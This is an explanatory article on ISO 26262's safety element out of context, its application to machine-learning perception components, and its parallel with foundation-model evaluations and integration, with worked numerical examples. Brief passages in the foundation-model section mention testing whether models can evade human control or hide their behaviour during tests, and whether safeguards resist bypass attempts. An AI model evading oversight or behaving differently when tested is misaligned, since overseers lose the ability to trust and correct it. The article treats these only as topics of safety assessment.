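# The safety element out of context in ISO 26262 and its application to foundation models

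## How ISO 26262 handles a component whose vehicle is not yet known

A safety element out of context (SEooC) is a part of a car, often a chip or software, that a supplier develops for safety-related use without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The term comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, so the standard covers an airbag that fires because a sensor has failed, but not a function that works as built and is not good enough.

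A chip's safety depends on the circuit around it and on what the car does with its output. Yet the chip's maker has to design it, test it and gather evidence of its safety before any carmaker has decided whether it will help to steer the car or heat the seats. Developers of foundation models, which are trained for many tasks without a particular final product in view, are in a similar position because other firms build their models into products that the developers may never have thought of. The literature has hardly discussed this parallel, though *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes in a comparison table that safety element out of context (SEooC) analysis resembles the evaluations that developers run on their models.

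### The usual order of work

Work under ISO 26262 normally runs from the top down, starting with an item, the vehicle-level system or combination of systems to which engineers apply the standard, such as the airbag system or the steering. Anything inside an item is an element, whether a system, a component, a hardware part or a unit of software. Engineers list the ways a malfunction of the item could hurt someone. They rate each hazardous event on how severe the harm would be, how likely people are to be exposed to the situation, and how well those people could control the outcome. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Events rated below A need only ordinary quality management.

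Every event with an ASIL then gets at least one safety goal, which engineers break down into requirements for specific hardware and software. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), Part 10 of the standard, illustrates this with an airbag. The hazard is that the airbag deploys when it should not, and the safety goal is that it deploys only in a crash that calls for it. The functional safety concept, which states what the system must do to reach the goal, can specify a redundant function to detect a collision. The technical safety concept states how hardware and software will do this, for instance with two independent accelerometers pointing in different directions and two independent firing circuits that must both close before the airbag deploys. Anyone reading the requirement for one of those accelerometers can trace it back to the hazard.

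An ASIL mostly determines how rigorously engineers must guard against systematic faults, meaning mistakes in specification or design. It adds numerical targets only for random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, so those targets do not apply to it. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, treats a software fault as either violating a safety requirement or not, and assigns it no failure rate.

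### Working from assumptions

An SEooC supplier has no item, and so no hazard analysis to inherit. It therefore assumes the missing information and documents its assumptions. According to Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, these assumptions cover hazards, safety goals, operating scenarios and an ASIL that fits the likely uses. The supplier must also assume a design for the element's surroundings, including its interfaces and any external safety mechanisms.

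The supplier develops the element to meet assumed safety requirements, which are those it assumes the future item will place on the element, such as "detect memory errors, to ASIL B". The supplier also states assumptions of use, which are conditions that the integrator, the firm that builds the element into its product, must meet for the supplier's claims to hold. An example is "the circuit board carries a separate watchdog timer that restarts the chip if it hangs".

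The supplier then works much as it normally would, designing the element, analysing how it can fail, and verifying it against the assumed requirements with the rigour that the chosen ASIL requires. It cannot run tests on the vehicle, because the vehicle does not exist yet. Intertek notes that the supplier must declare each step of the standard's lifecycle that it omits or reduces, and justify the change.

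The supplier then hands over a safety manual, which sets out the assumptions, the limits of the element and the instructions for integrating it. The supplier also writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the element is acceptably safe. For an SEooC, this argument covers only the assumed requirements. A label such as "ASIL D" on an SEooC is therefore a development target. According to Intertek, the final ASIL becomes valid only after integration.

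The last step belongs to the integrator, who by now has a real vehicle with real safety goals. The ZVEI guideline lists what the integrator must do:

- compare the assumed safety requirements with those that follow from the actual system;
- make sure that the assumptions of use hold;
- cover by other means any safety requirement that the element does not meet;
- follow the safety manual, and justify every departure from it.

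Eclipse S-CORE's *ISO 26262*, a process page from an open-source project for car software, explicitly leaves the standard's entire concept phase, including hazard analysis, to the system integrator.

The standard's guidance on developing an SEooC is in clause 9 of Part 10, which takes about eight pages to work through three cases: a system, a hardware component and a software component. Part 10 is informative only. It explains the standard and imposes no requirements, and where it conflicts with another part, the other part prevails. The 2018 edition is still the published one, but a third is in preparation. The draft of the new Part 10, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), entered a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, and the part remains informative under the draft's scope statement. Ward (2025), in *Evolution of Functional Safety*, expected the third edition to be published in the last quarter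 of 2027, subject to change.

### The logic of a contract

Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues complain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the guidance tells engineers to assume this information and validate it later, but doesn't show them how. They propose writing the arrangement as a contract that pairs an assumption A about the element's surroundings with a guarantee G about its behaviour. Combined with the integrator's checks in the ZVEI guideline, this gives three statements.

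1. If A holds, then G holds.
2. A holds in this vehicle.
3. G, together with what the other elements guarantee, is enough to meet the real safety requirement R.

The supplier shows the first and the integrator shows the other two. R follows only from all three together. If A is false in some vehicle, the supplier's statement is still true, because it covers only the case where A holds, but the supplier's evidence does not show whether the element will behave as hoped in that vehicle.

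Suppose a supplier sells a motor controller and guarantees that, within 30 milliseconds of an internal fault, it will reach a safe state in which it no longer drives the motor. The guarantee assumes that the vehicle keeps the controller powered for those 30 milliseconds. The first customer's vehicle does so, and it can tolerate such a fault for 50 milliseconds before anything dangerous can happen, which leaves 20 milliseconds to spare. If the design also relies on a relay that starts to open once the controller has stopped, the relay must open within those 20 milliseconds. A relay that needs 15 milliseconds brings the total to 45 and meets the requirement, but one that needs 25 brings it to 55, so the vehicle fails the requirement even though the controller is the same.

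A second vehicle tolerates the fault for only 20 milliseconds. The controller performs as its supplier promised but is 10 milliseconds too late. The third statement fails because the guarantee, though true, is too weak for this vehicle. In a third vehicle, the fault also cuts the power after 5 milliseconds. The second statement then fails, and the 30-millisecond guarantee no longer applies, however long that vehicle can tolerate the fault.

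The integrator of the second vehicle has several options. The supplier could change the element, perhaps by speeding up fault detection so that the controller stops within 18 milliseconds, but would then have to revisit the affected evidence. The integrator could instead change the item, perhaps by lowering the limit on motor torque so that a fault might take 35 milliseconds to become dangerous. It could add a safety measure, such as an independent monitor that cuts the motor off within 15 milliseconds, but the monitor would need its own evidence. Or it could reject the controller and buy another. The ZVEI guideline considers an element unsuitable where the requirements or assumptions do not match, unless the integrator adds further measures.

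Šljivo and colleagues applied their contracts to real software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader to a stored position. They developed it as an SEooC and reused it in two machines from the same product line. One assumed requirement, at ASIL B, was that the arm must stop within 0.04 radians of the stored position. The larger loader works only on closed construction sites, on tasks that need little precision, so an inaccurate stop is not a hazard. The requirement therefore dropped to quality management, and the machine's failure to meet the underlying accuracy assumptions no longer mattered. The smaller loader raises its arm twice as fast and often works outside construction sites, so the requirement stayed at ASIL B. Meeting the assumptions required a better angle sensor and an error-detecting code to protect the stored position.

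Other assumptions had to hold in every machine. The component switches itself off above a certain driving speed, and every integrator must set that speed at 20 km/h or less; the larger loader used 20 and the smaller one 10. Šljivo and colleagues call contracts with such assumptions strong, and contracts that matter only in some machines weak. This distinction lets an integrator ignore a failed assumption only when nothing in the vehicle depends on the guarantee attached to it.

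### Who has to prove what

Firms have long argued about this division of labour, although it is clear on paper. Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012), in *Safety Element out of Context*, found that requirements based on assumptions are ambiguous, which makes it hard to allocate responsibility along the development chain. Their test case was a generic software driver for electric motors that could be used in power steering.

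In China, three new mandatory standards for automatic braking, driver assistance and automated driving make functional safety documents a condition of market access. 董 (2026), in *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考*, reports how the safety team at the chip maker Novosense divides the burden of proof. The chip maker proves that it developed the chip under stated assumptions and that the chip meets its ASIL when those assumptions hold. The supplier that builds the chip into a control unit proves that it integrated the chip correctly and that the assumptions hold in the real system. The carmaker proves that the vehicle meets its safety goals. Driving tests cannot replace this proof because they cannot reproduce every way a chip may fail internally.

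Most of the disputes the team describes are about assumptions of use. In the most common one, a chip maker declares its chip fit for uses up to ASIL C, and a customer puts it in an ASIL D controller. The chip maker says this is outside the declared scope, and the customer says the boundary was never clear. Such a use can be acceptable if the customer divides the requirement between redundant elements or adds equivalent safety mechanisms, but the customer then has to supply the evidence for these measures.

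Another dispute, which is harder to spot, concerns the metrics that chip makers publish for how well a chip's safety mechanisms cover its possible hardware faults. If the safety manual assumes an external watchdog but the customer relies on the chip's internal one, the published figures no longer hold for that system, even though the chip and its data sheet are unchanged. The Novosense team's remedy is a development interface agreement that records who delivers which evidence, who confirms it and how thoroughly.

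### Functions that nobody asked for

A supplier selling to many customers will include functions that some of them do not need. If the hypothetical motor controller can also brake the car by running the motor as a generator, a customer with no use for this function still receives its code. The supplier regards the code as finished work, developed to the stated ASIL, but it adds unwanted behaviour to the customer's safety-related system that none of the customer's requirements call for.

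ISO 26262 allows the customer to leave such code in place. Under clause 10.4.6 of Part 6, as quoted in the ZVEI guideline, assuring that the unspecified functions stay deactivated is an acceptable means of compliance. Aviation projects may have to remove the code. Removing it leaves the customer with a special version that no longer benefits from the confidence gained through use in many other projects.

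ZVEI suggests several ways to show that deactivated code stays deactivated. The integrator can monitor the program's control flow while it runs, and check that the application calls only the interface functions it needs, with correct parameters. The compiler can leave unused library functions out of the final program. Coverage analysis, which records which code runs during tests, can confirm that the application uses only the intended interface functions. The integrator must also argue that the general-purpose element brings more benefit than a custom-made one.

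### Is it worth the trouble?

McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of the whole procedure. They give a deliberately simple example, an electric vehicle with flat "pancake" motors on which one of them advised. A car might have one such motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. It might also drive only the rear wheels, with either a single motor on the axle or a separate one for each wheel. An analysis out of context has to deal with all four layouts, and the same fault can have quite different effects in each. A motor that seizes at one wheel drags the car to the side, while one that drives a whole axle slows both wheels together. McDermid and colleagues have found that covering all these possibilities is more complex than analysing one actual design.

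They are surely right about that, but the case for the SEooC is economic and rests on comparing one hard analysis with a long series of easier ones. The report by 董 points out that a chip maker cannot design a new chip for every car model. For Šljivo and colleagues, the purpose of reusing an element is to reuse its evidence as well, because reusing the element alone saves too little.

If analysing an element for one known vehicle costs 1 unit, analysing it out of context costs k units, and each integrator's check of the assumptions costs c, then reuse across n vehicles is cheaper when k + nc is less than n, or when n is greater than k / (1 − c). With invented values of 4 for k and 0.3 for c, reuse is cheaper from the sixth vehicle onwards. If c is 0.8, it is cheaper only from the twenty-first. Mass-produced chips and widely used software libraries go into far more than twenty-one vehicle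 designs, but a specialised motor may not. Firms are also tempted to save money on the check. Intertek describes the integrator's effort as potentially significant and compliance with the safety manual as often neglected, and it attributes most integration problems to violated assumptions rather than to technical failures.

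## Machine-learning perception components as safety elements out of context

Unlike the supplier of a motor controller, the supplier of a camera-based pedestrian detector cannot write down what the component has to do and test it against that description, because nobody has managed to write down what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers instead use machine learning, showing a neural network many labelled images and adjusting its numerical weights until it draws boxes around the people in them. Training is expensive and many vehicles need a detector, so suppliers have a strong incentive to develop one out of context and sell it widely.

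Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, described the difficulty when the standard was in its first edition. Engineers can check each level of requirements against the one above it only if they have specified the component's behaviour in full. With a trained detector, training images replace the detailed specification, and no set of images is complete. Salay and colleagues thought a complete specification might be impossible in principle, since people seem to define categories such as "pedestrian" partly by example. Rules can still catch some errors, such as a "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. About 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply to machine learning at all. One of the inapplicable techniques is the rule against reusing variable names, which has no counterpart in a network of weights.

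They recommended dropping the requirement for a complete specification for functions that cannot be fully specified, and adding safeguards such as a second detector trained on different data. They also advised against using a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. A car built that way has no separate pedestrian detector for a supplier to provide.

In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) agreed that engineers cannot fully verify what they cannot fully specify. They nevertheless suggested that the SEooC workflow "might be a hint" for organising the development of a perception system while the rest of the driving function is unknown. This is reasonable, because a supplier can document its assumptions about a learned component and an integrator can check them, much as they would for a chip.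 It is harder to decide what evidence would show that the component meets an assumed requirement.

### Hazards without a malfunction

A detector may fail to detect a man in a dark coat at dusk even though the chip works, the code has no bug, and the network runs as trained. Functional safety concerns malfunctions, so it does not cover this failure to detect him.

ISO (2022) addresses such cases in ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a limit on performance, such as a camera's range. An insufficiency becomes dangerous when a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and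 brakes. The system's low accuracy is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

An insufficiency in one element may endanger people by itself or only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere. The supplier of a detector therefore cannot tell how dangerous a missed pedestrian is, because one vehicle may have a radar that detects what the camera misses, while another may have no radar. The vehicle can also make the detector perform worse. ISO mentions the optical properties of the windscreen and vibration where a sensor is mounted, and a supplier would need assumptions of use for both.

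Clause 4.4.3 of ISO 21448:2022, in the part on managing SOTIF work, covers the "SOTIF-related element out of context". The standard therefore allows for SOTIF work that may start on an element before there is a vehicle for it.

An ASIL gives little information about any of this. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026), by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Because the driver remains responsible throughout, the paper's hazard analysis rates unintended activation below ASIL A. Its SOTIF analysis of the same feature identifies a potentially severe hazard, in which the perception software misjudges the road as suitable and prompts the driver to let go of the wheel. The paper criticises firms for often exempting components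 rated below ASIL A from further safety analysis.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in production vehicles, with a focus on machine learning. It is a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers turn the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers allocate to an AI system into more specific AI safety requirements. They also refine the definition of the system's input space, meaning the situations and data it must handle, and write dataset requirements linked to the AI safety requirements. If they later retrain the model, they must validate and approve it again before redeploying it.

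Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and is still done at vehicle level. The specification also sets no detailed criteria for an acceptable AI system, because ISO considers the applications too varied. It offers principles for building a "project-specific assurance argument", which are awkward to apply for a supplier that does not yet have a project. None of its headings mentions development out of context.

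According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), developers may trace an AI safety requirement to an assumption or to a requirement from the vehicle. They must also report any requirement that the system does not fully meet, or meets only in part of its input space. A supplier could still plausibly develop an ML component out of context by starting from assumed requirements and including these reports in its safety manual.

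### From missed stop signs to a test score

Hawkins wrote this use case for BSI, the British standards body. It concerns a component that finds traffic signs in the camera images of an automated vehicle. The vehicle's engineers first decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, then divide that by the number they expect it to encounter to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. With invented figures, if the vehicle may miss one stop sign per 1,000 miles and encounters 100, the component may miss 1% of them. If the same vehicle drives on a road network with 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the component may miss only 0.2%.

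The camera records each sign in many frames, so the vehicle has several chances to detect it. The engineers use the frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs, the vehicle's top speed and its worst-case braking to set a requirement that the component correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They also limit false detections and require the component to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

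The next step is to translate these requirements into something machine-learning engineers can measure. Hawkins requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. This score combines how many signs the component finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. It measures fit on the image rather than in metres, so the engineers must show that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy the original requirements. If a supplier advertises only the score, the integrator has to show this instead.

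The vehicle is to drive in the UK, but the roughly 52,000 images show German roads and were taken with a different camera. The developers remove signs that British roads do not have, argue that the cameras are comparable, and create synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain. They also start from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck, because the scenes are similar enough to speed up training. They then train the network further and verify it again for the new vehicle. This saves effort, but much less than reusing evidence would, which is what Šljivo and colleagues wanted from an SEooC.

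People who took no part in the development assemble the verification images. The main concern is fog, in which the component must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. In the test, the chosen model's score stayed at 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. If such a result is inadequate, the developers can improve the data or the design, or ask the vehicle's engineers to restrict driving to lighter fog. A supplier working out of context has no vehicle engineers to ask, so it can only state the limit in its safety manual and leave integrators to determine whether they can accept it.

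### A full safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), published before ISO/PAS 8800, presents a full safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, which calls for 34 items of documentation and evidence.

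SMIRK's operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed to function, is deliberately very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks whether the image resembles the training data and whether the detection is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

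Borg and colleagues tested the detector on 208,884 simulated images, using human figures that it had not seen in training.

| Measure | Limit applied | Detector alone | With check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
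| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, which could make the car brake for no reason. The check solved that problem but also rejected many real pedestrians, which raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The results still pass, though in the last row this depends on which limit applies. Borg and colleagues' written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, while their test report uses 3%.

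The design of the safety cage also depends on SMIRK's operating environment. Its check for unfamiliar images worked poorly at close range, so Borg and colleagues turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They attribute the problem to a shortage of close pedestrians in the training data, a shortage they consider reasonable for country roads but a carmaker planning a city car would not. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of machine-learning verification that also draws on industry workshops, raises the possibility that each system will need its own cage.

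In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, SMIRK always began braking at the first opportunity, so the detector's supplier could report success in every one. The car still hit the pedestrian twice, and the carmaker would have to explain those collisions. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hardly slowed before the impact. In the other, braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second.

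The hazard analysis also depends on whether a human is driving. Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian highly controllable because the driver can brake. A driverless car would not have that protection, so its maker would probably need a lower miss rate from the same detector.

### How often it gets dark

An operational design domain usually lists the conditions that a system may encounter. For a learned component, it also matters how often they occur.

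Suppose a supplier's detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, and its stated domain includes both. Assume pedestrians are equally common per mile at all hours. A car that does 5% of its driving at night misses 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195% of pedestrians. A delivery van that does 40% of its driving at night misses 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%, more than four times as many. Both vehicles stay within the stated domain and use identical software. If the supplier had promised a miss rate of at most 0.3%, the promise would hold for the car but not the van. To keep it, the supplier would need an assumption of use that no more than about 10% of driving is at night.

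In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) build this kind of weighted sum into a safety case that connects a detector's errors to the risk of a crash. They multiply the rate of dangerous errors in each condition by the condition's frequency, which they note may vary with geography. In their case study, a car using a lidar-based detector approaches a stationary vehicle. Crowded scenes make up only about 3.5% of the frames but contribute nearly 90% of the upper bound on dangerous errors. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 4.5% of crowded frames, compared with 5.2% of other frames. But the test data contained only 67 suitable crowded frames, so the margin of error was wide and the cautious estimate for crowded frames rose to 11%. A carmaker whose vehicles are in crowded streets much of the time would be relying heavily on those 67 frames.

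The same study shows how much the surrounding software matters. A crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of 55, because five are enough to interrupt the braking dangerously but the car's tracking software keeps track of the vehicle ahead through nine more. With a tracker that drops the vehicle after four missed frames, the threshold falls to nine. For uncrowded scenes, this raises the bound from about 0.001% to about 1%, with no change to the detector. The calculation treats misses as independent, which Salay and colleagues concede is wrong for unusual-looking cars, since a detector may miss them in frame after frame.

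With the check for unfamiliar images, SMIRK's detector found only 78% of partly hidden pedestrians. This low rate hardly affected the average because only 1,031 images showed such pedestrians. If about a fifth of pedestrians were partly hidden, the overall miss rate would reach 7%, the limit that Borg and colleagues set for pedestrians within 50 metres.

A supplier could publish a miss rate for each condition instead of promising an average, and let integrators apply their own frequencies. Or it could guarantee the same maximum miss rate in every condition, much as Hawkins requires a score of 0.90 across the whole range of weather and light. The second option is easier for integrators but harder for the supplier, which in the invented example would have to cut its detector's miss rate at night almost sevenfold to guarantee 0.3%. Both options work only for conditions that the supplier has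 thought to measure. If the detector also misses people carrying umbrellas more often and nobody has tested for this, the published miss rates will be too low for a rainy city, and the integrator will have no way of knowing.

### The chip, the model and the next version

Hawkins's use case covers only the shortcomings of the trained component and assumes that other work covers faults in the computer that runs it. ISO/PAS 8800 refers developers to ISO 26262 for those faults. A chip or operating system developed as an SEooC can therefore come with good evidence that it executes a neural network correctly, but that evidence doesn't show that the network detects cyclists. An integrator buying a driving platform needs to know whether a safety claim covers the chip, the operating system or the trained model. A driving model supplied to several carmakers would need its own assumptions about cameras,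 tracking software, drivers and traffic.

The evidence for a trained model also goes out of date quickly, because developers retrain perception models whenever they find useful new data. In 2017, Salay and colleagues warned that even a small change to the training data can produce a network with a very different internal structure, which makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse. The 2021 safety case by Salay and colleagues reduces the work of reassessment, because the supplier can run the retrained model on the same test sets, replace the measured error rates and recalculate everything that depends on them. But the result also depends on each vehicle's tracker and on how often the vehicle meets each condition, so a supplier with twenty customers would need twenty recalculations, most of them using figures that only the carmakers have.

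## Treating a foundation model as a safety element out of context

The supplier of a pedestrian detector knows that its product will go into a vehicle and detect people, but the developer of a foundation model may sell the same model to a hospital, a shipping company and a publisher. The developer has to choose its tests before it knows who the customers will be or how they will use the model. Each customer then has to decide how far it can rely on those tests for its own product.

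McDermid and colleagues divide safety work into upstream and downstream. Downstream safety is what car and aircraft engineers have always done. They assess a system in its context of use, starting from the harm it could do there. Upstream safety concerns the model itself, whatever anyone builds with it. Typical questions are whether the model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Developers answer them mainly with evaluations (evals), which test a model's capabilities or behaviour, usually before release. McDermid and colleagues call SEooC analysis "similar in concept to evals".

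The two are similar in timing but can measure very different things. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how British and American government institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software and AI development, and how well its safeguards resisted attempts to bypass them.

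The same paper describes a purpose-built system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can harm these patients, so the engineers counted how often the system recommended one. It did so in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made sudden changes in 3% of the same cases. After the engineers changed the training to penalise sudden changes, the system's rate fell to 8%. Engineers need to ask what could go wrong in an intensive care unit before they would know to measure this.

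### A module in a larger safety case

Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one created "without an explicit consideration of the final system" that will contain it, whereas an SEooC supplier has to make assumptions about that system.

The BIG argument (short for balanced, integrated and grounded) is a template for a whole safety case, built from modules. The top module contains the argument that using AI is ethically acceptable. One or more system modules below it contain the argument that a particular product, such as a ship or a hospital service, is safe in its surroundings. Each system module depends on modules for the AI models inside the product. For a single-purpose model, the module follows AMLAS, the method Borg and colleagues used for their pedestrian detector, to show that the model meets requirements derived from the product's hazards.

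A general-purpose model has a different module, whose top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. The developer defends this claim by arguing, for each capability, either that the model is unable to cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk sufficiently.

Since firms often adapt general-purpose models to a single purpose, an optional link joins the two kinds of module. An SEooC's safety manual would fit naturally at this link, but Habli and colleagues say little about what should pass between the modules. The general module contains claims about bioweapons and deception, while the maker of a hospital tool needs claims about omitted allergies and altered doses. Habli and colleagues do recommend the same order of work that an SEooC supplier and its integrator follow. Developers should first establish with high confidence that a model does not,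 for example, hide its behaviour during tests, and the safety risk should then be assessed as soon as the context of deployment is known.

In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) extend the BIG argument to integrators, the firms that build closed models (those whose inner workings the developer keeps private) into safety-critical products. Their examples of general-purpose AI in such products range from clinical chatbots to software that explains an automated car's decisions as it drives. They find that the development of these models can be more complex than context-specific assurance methods were designed to handle. They propose upstream and downstream considerations for integrators, based on the BIG argument and published methods.

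*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to proposals for a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, because the stages of development affect one another. The objection also applies to an SEooC, which divides the safety argument between firms. Carmakers can accept this division because the supplier states its assumptions and can show how it developed the element. The integrator of a closed model usually gets much less information about either.

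### The two practices part by part

The table below pairs each part of an SEooC with the nearest thing that model developers and integrators already produce. It is a reconstruction, because McDermid and colleagues do not work out their comparison in detail.

| Part of an SEooC | Nearest practice for foundation models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed safety requirements | Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks | Requirements about ordinary errors in a product |
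| Assumptions of use | Usage policies | A link from each condition to the claim that depends on it |
| Safety manual | System cards and technical documentation | Limits and instructions tied to safety claims |
| Verification evidence | Evaluations, audits and attempts to break safeguards | Results for a product's own requirements, and evidence about development |
| Integration check | The integrator's own tests | Stated assumptions to check the product against |
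| Change control | Version notices and withdrawal dates | An analysis of which earlier evidence still holds |

Capability thresholds rest on more assumptions about context than they seem to. Habli and colleagues discuss a Google DeepMind threshold that a model would reach if it could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. They point out that this threshold is already based on the model being something like a public source of knowledge, and that harm also requires a person with hostile intentions and the means to act on them. An SEooC supplier would record these conditions as assumptions. If a developer recorded that its result applied only to a chatbot with the developer's own filters on, a firm planning to connect the model to laboratory equipment would know the result did not cover its product.

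Usage policies are the nearest thing to assumptions of use, but they aren't attached to guarantees. A policy might require a qualified person to review any medical output. If this were an assumption of use, the integrator could tell from the accompanying guarantee whether a claimed error rate applied before or after the review, and how careful the reviewer had to be.

A system card is a public report on a model's tests and safeguards. McDermid and colleagues use the card for o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, as their example. Such a card helps readers judge whether the developer was right to release the model. An engineer building a product with the model needs other information, such as how long a document can get before the model starts to miss parts of it, and what to do about that.

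The verification evidence lacks more than a few tests. Feakins and colleagues (2026) argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at an engine are one of many steps. They criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest on the developer's failure to find problems at release. Evaluations therefore correspond only to the test reports in an SEooC supplier's files, and McDermid and colleagues give them too much credit in their comparison.

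Change control is difficult because both the developer and the integrator can change the model. When a developer withdraws a version that customers reach over the internet, those customers have to move to another, and the withdrawal notice does not tell them which tests to repeat. Integrators also alter models themselves, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on the integrator's own data. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that such changes can weaken a model's safety features or make it more capable of harm. Under ISO 26262, an integrator that altered an SEooC in this way would have to produce its own evidence to justify the change.

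### Passing on the ways a model goes wrong

McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers could give integrators a list of deviation classes, general ways a model's output can differ from what it should be. The idea comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed for process plants. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow in the plant. "No flow" in a cooling pipe, for example, might make a reactor overheat. The guide words are the same for every plant, but the consequences of a deviation depend on what the pipe is for.

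The developer of a foundation model would supply the general part, and the integrator would translate each class into hazards of its own product. The classes and hazards below are invented. McDermid and colleagues discuss the voyage plan application, in which a language model plans routes for autonomous ships.

| Deviation class | In a summary of a patient's records | In a ship's voyage plan |
|---|---|---|
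| Leaves something out | No mention of an allergy | No mention of a sandbank |
| Adds something untrue | A drug the patient never took | A buoy that does not exist |
| Changes a value | 5 mg becomes 50 mg | A depth of 5 metres becomes 50 |
| Uses old information | A drug the patient stopped last year | A channel that closed last year |

This uses what each party knows. The developer has seen its model fail at thousands of tasks, but only the hospital knows what a missing allergy leads to, and it may never have seen the model fail. A list of deviation classes alone would still leave the integrator to find out how often each deviation occurs. The list would be more useful if the developer added the triggering conditions, as in SOTIF work. For example, the developer could state that omissions become more common in long documents or when a fact appears only once.

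### One missing allergy in 10,000 letters

Suppose a software firm uses a foundation model to build a tool that summarises hospital discharge letters for family doctors. If a summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor who relies on it could prescribe the drug. The firm and the hospital consider how often other records would reveal the mistake, and decide that the tool must omit an allergy in fewer than 1 in 10,000 letters.

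No general evaluation supplies that figure, because it depends on this hospital's letters, including their abbreviations and templates, and on the firm's instructions to the model. Demonstrating it also takes far more letters than one might expect.

If the tool omits an allergy with probability p in each letter, and the letters are independent, the chance of seeing no omissions in n letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below the target requires n to be large enough that a tool exactly at the target would have only a 5% chance of producing no omissions. For a small target, n is about 3 divided by the target, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A target of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 representative letters with no omissions. A developer that tested its model on 1,000 such letters and found no omissions would have shown only that the rate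 was below about 1 in 333, which is thirty times the target.

A test that allows one omission needs about 47,000 letters, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. The tool must also be much better than the requirement to pass reliably. If its true rate is one omitted allergy per 20,000 letters, half the permitted rate, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 letters without an omission.

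McDermid and colleagues contrast safety engineering's failure-rate targets with evaluation results. The hospital's target for the discharge tool is modest compared with aviation's, where engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even so, a benchmark of a few hundred questions could not show that the tool meets the hospital's target.

The firm can save some work by testing only letters that mention an allergy. If 20% of the hospital's letters do, the tool meets the requirement if it omits the allergy in fewer than 1 in 2,000 of them, and 6,000 such letters without an omission are enough evidence. A clinician who takes two minutes to compare each summary with its letter would need 200 hours. But at an allergy clinic where every letter mentions an allergy, a tool that only just met the requirement at the hospital would omit one in 1 in 2,000 letters, five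 times the limit. As with the detector and night driving, the firm would need an assumption of use about how often the difficult case occurs.

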